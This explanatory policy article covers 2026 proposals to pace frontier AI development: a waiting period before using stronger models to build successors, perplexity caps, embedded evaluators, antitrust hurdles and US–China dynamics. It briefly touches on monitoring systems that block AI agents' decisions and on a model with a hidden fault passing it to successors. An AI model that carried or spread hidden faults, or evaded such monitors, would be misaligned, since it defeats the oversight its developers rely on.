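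On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for a law. In June he had mainly wanted governments to test models before release. Now he wanted them to watch what companies do with models they haven't released, and some of these may be the most dangerous. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarizes his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

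- **Risk assessments.** A company must assess a model's risks whenever it starts training the model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company must wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
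- **Pacing the frontier.** Once a model reaches certain levels of ability, the company can't go on to train or use it unless safety and security have improved to match.

In a review of the essay, Mowshowitz supports these principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed very little.

Anthropic also took steps alone, which Amodei calls experiments rather than lasting commitments. It delayed training its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment (how well a model's aims match what its developers intend). It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and it began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It also adopted a short-term speed limit of its own.

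### How a speed limit would work

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Each atom that splits releases particles that split others, and the rods absorb enough of those particles to keep the reaction steady. In AI research, each model similarly helps to make a better one, and a waiting period would keep that process from accelerating out of control.

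Under the proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially. After a company finished training a model, somebody would judge whether it was significantly better than existing ones. If it was, people would have two or three months to study it before it could help develop its successor. The wait could be useful even if it didn't slow development, because a model with a hidden fault might pass that fault on.

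The size of the delay depends on what the company does in the meantime. Suppose every model takes the same amount of work, and each doubles the speed of the company's researchers. The first model takes 120 days to build, and the next three take 60, 30 and 15, so the company has all four after 225 days. If the company had to wait 75 days after each model before starting on the next, the four would take 450 days, and each new model would come more than 75 days after the last, however good the models became.

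But the wording restricts only the new model, so the company could keep using its older ones. The table shows how much that matters.

| Model | No speed limit | 75-day wait, all work stops | 75-day wait, work continues with older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | day 120 | day 120 | day 120 |
| Second | day 180 | day 255 | day 218 |
| Third | day 210 | day 360 | day 278 |
| Fourth | day 225 | day 450 | day 315 |

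In the last column, the company does 75 days' work on the second model at the old speed while it waits to use the first. It then finishes the remaining 45 days' work in about 23 days. The fourth model arrives 90 days late instead of 225. The wait also no longer guarantees a minimum gap between models, since the fourth comes only 38 days after the third.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who forecast AI progress, reached similar results with a more detailed model. They estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. The forecasters also assume that every improvement, however small, triggers a wait. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many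 steps, none of them "significant" by itself.

Anthropic's own speed limit is 14 days, though a new model can do safety and security work immediately. In the example above, a 14-day wait would delay the fourth model by three weeks if the company kept working with older models. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. He thinks postponing the training run loses only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

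### What to measure

Companies must first agree on what to slow before they can commit to slowing AI development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists several possibilities, including a model's abilities, the computing power that goes into it, and how a company divides its resources between serving existing models and developing new ones.

On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its *log-perplexity* is

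−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent probability would score 0.69. Researchers measure the score after the first and most general stage of training, on text the model has not seen.

OpenAI usually keeps such figures secret, but Pachocki published them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what the company's models could do at different scores:

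| Log-perplexity | What the models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | Reason usefully in writing (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities, which OpenAI can't yet identify |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a score that none will exceed until they can better understand and monitor their models. They would then set the next limit. One milestone might be a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

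The measure remains useful after models get every question right on ordinary tests, and it reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee calls it a much better guide than computing power alone, because companies have been getting more out of the same hardware.

But differences in score are small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the whole improvement from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37 to 47 percent. A limit would therefore require precise measurement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that companies train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently. An outside body could partly solve this by scoring every model on the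 same secret text, per character instead of per token.

Companies can also improve a model after the stage that perplexity measures. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the effect of this using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most cut the speed of progress by about half. It might do less, because companies would put more effort into improvements that the cap didn't limit.

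Choosing the limit is also hard. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Companies would have to set the limit before they knew what models above it could do, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

Anthropic has proposed tracking how the research is done instead. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three measures from September:

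- **Automation.** Anthropic's model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August, and had taken some part in more than 90 percent.
- **Supervision.** Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents.
- **Safety's share.** In one week of July, 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

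Unlike perplexity, these figures could show whether safety work grows along with automation. But Anthropic itself decides when Claude has "led" a task and what counts as safety work. Outsiders also can't use the number of blocked decisions to judge whether the monitors stepped in as often as they should have.

Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks this is currently a more promising way to slow down than asking officials to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities.

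### Outside checks and competition law

Once companies have a measure, each needs to know that the others aren't cheating. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares this problem to the one negotiators of the Partial Test Ban Treaty faced in 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Similarly, nobody can tell from a distance whether an AI in a data center is training its own successor.

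Checking compliance with the speed limit therefore requires someone inside the company. The limit depends on which model researchers use for which work, and an embedded evaluator could find this in the company's records. Judging the purpose of the work would be harder. A method that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning makes the model both safer and more capable, so a company could call its work on such a method safety research and continue it during the wait.

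Evaluators also need adequate access. Mowshowitz writes that companies have given them some access, but not to everything an employee sees, partly to protect trade secrets. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification young and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. The tools the July letter asked for do not exist yet.

American competition law is another obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. If a court decides that an agreement does nothing except restrict output, the agreement is illegal regardless of the reasons for it. A promise by rival laboratories to develop AI more slowly could fall into this category.

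Good intentions are a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. According to Holland & Knight, companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each chose its own timetable. But then no company could rely on the others to slow down.

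Amodei suggested the government could mediate or waive the rules. A law that imposes the same waiting period on all companies would avoid most of the difficulty, since they would not need to agree on anything with each other. It would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate, but Congress would first have to pass it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei admitting in September that this can take time while AI advances very quickly.

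### Washington and Beijing

The American government's first response was hostile. Within three days of the September essay, President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

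The White House's position later came somewhat closer to that of the companies. In his November essay, Amodei mentions a White House accord on superintelligence that recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also welcomes a hotline on which the American and Chinese governments can report AI incidents to each other. Neither measure limits the pace of AI development.

Chinese officials rejected the idea too. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports that the foreign ministry accused the heads of American AI companies of stirring up confrontation. The minister of state security complained that some countries use national security as an excuse to keep advanced technology from others. He had in mind American limits on chip exports, which Amodei argues in his essay should be tighter. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China*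 (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the Chinese industry analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running".

Leicht and Singer think the Chinese position may change once companies there see similar dangers in their own models. A formal model of an AI race, described in The New Indian Express, supports this. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up until it grows more afraid of a catastrophe. A shortage of chips doesn't stop it. The newspaper criticizes Amodei's essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing information about incidents with China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is more willing to use pressure. He argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it in second place forever, so the United States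 should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a deal that binds both countries.

The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could inspect Chinese laboratories well enough to enforce an agreement on pacing, and that pacing would therefore slow only the United States.

Chinese models have appeared about seven months behind the best American ones on average. Lifland's estimates suggest that a legal wait would delay American companies by two to five months, which would use up much of that lead if Chinese companies kept their current pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doubts that they would, because they train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already proved, and buy data after the price has fallen. Without this help, China would be about 13 or 14 months behind.

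Giving up computing power would also shrink American companies' lead less than people might expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that they have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By this rough calculation, American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose about a quarter of that lead.

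This suggests that the United States could slow down modestly on its own without losing its lead. It doesn't support a slowdown of several years, because Chinese companies would eventually catch up and might well then advance on their own.

### Who gains from the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Critics of pacing make the same charge. Il Foglio explains that a precaution only Anthropic takes costs it money, but if the state imposes the precaution on everyone, it can give Anthropic an advantage over companies less able to pay. Economists call this kind of alliance "Bootleggers and Baptists", because bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales that Baptists supported on principle. Il Foglio writes that in this case the same person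 plays both parts.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators may not be independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. The objection is reasonable. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, measures that improved pollution audits in Gujarat, would help address it.

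Some details of the plan count against the charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would not have to meet them until it had nearly caught up. The speed limit would hold back whoever had just built the most capable model and give close rivals time to draw level, reducing the leader's advantage. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any rule that would protect companies from lawsuits because they had complied with federal law. A company that wanted only to write its own rules would probably ask for the opposite. However, the leading companies could still benefit as a group if the cost of complying kept other companies from reaching the frontier.

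Brivael Le Pogam, an entrepreneur whom Freedom Bunker quotes, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while nobody can measure the risks well, but he would rather give this power to the government than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

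Those commercial interests are very large. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay, which came shortly after the sale. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the new precautions to cost the company much. Google, whose AI chief had also supported pacing, released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

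Slowing AI development would also delay any benefits. The Dossier asks whether anyone would tell a man with advanced cancer that a committee had held up his treatment. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent half of the world's roughly 170,000 deaths a day, a 90-day delay would result in nearly 8 million deaths, about 0.1 percent of everyone alive. For people now living, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI kills everybody by more than 0.1 percentage points. Whether it lowered the chance that much would depend on what researchers did with the 90 days.

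### Critics who want to stop

Other critics object that pacing changes too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, when the only safe option was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, six 14-day waits will have given humanity 84 more days.

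He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", a position Buterin and Mowshowitz have defended against the writer Scott Alexander.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that AI can be made safe, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country, since the worry about authoritarian states would not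 apply.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Chinese leaders that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed because those leaders were determined to race, American companies would resume the research, but as slowly as they could without losing to China.
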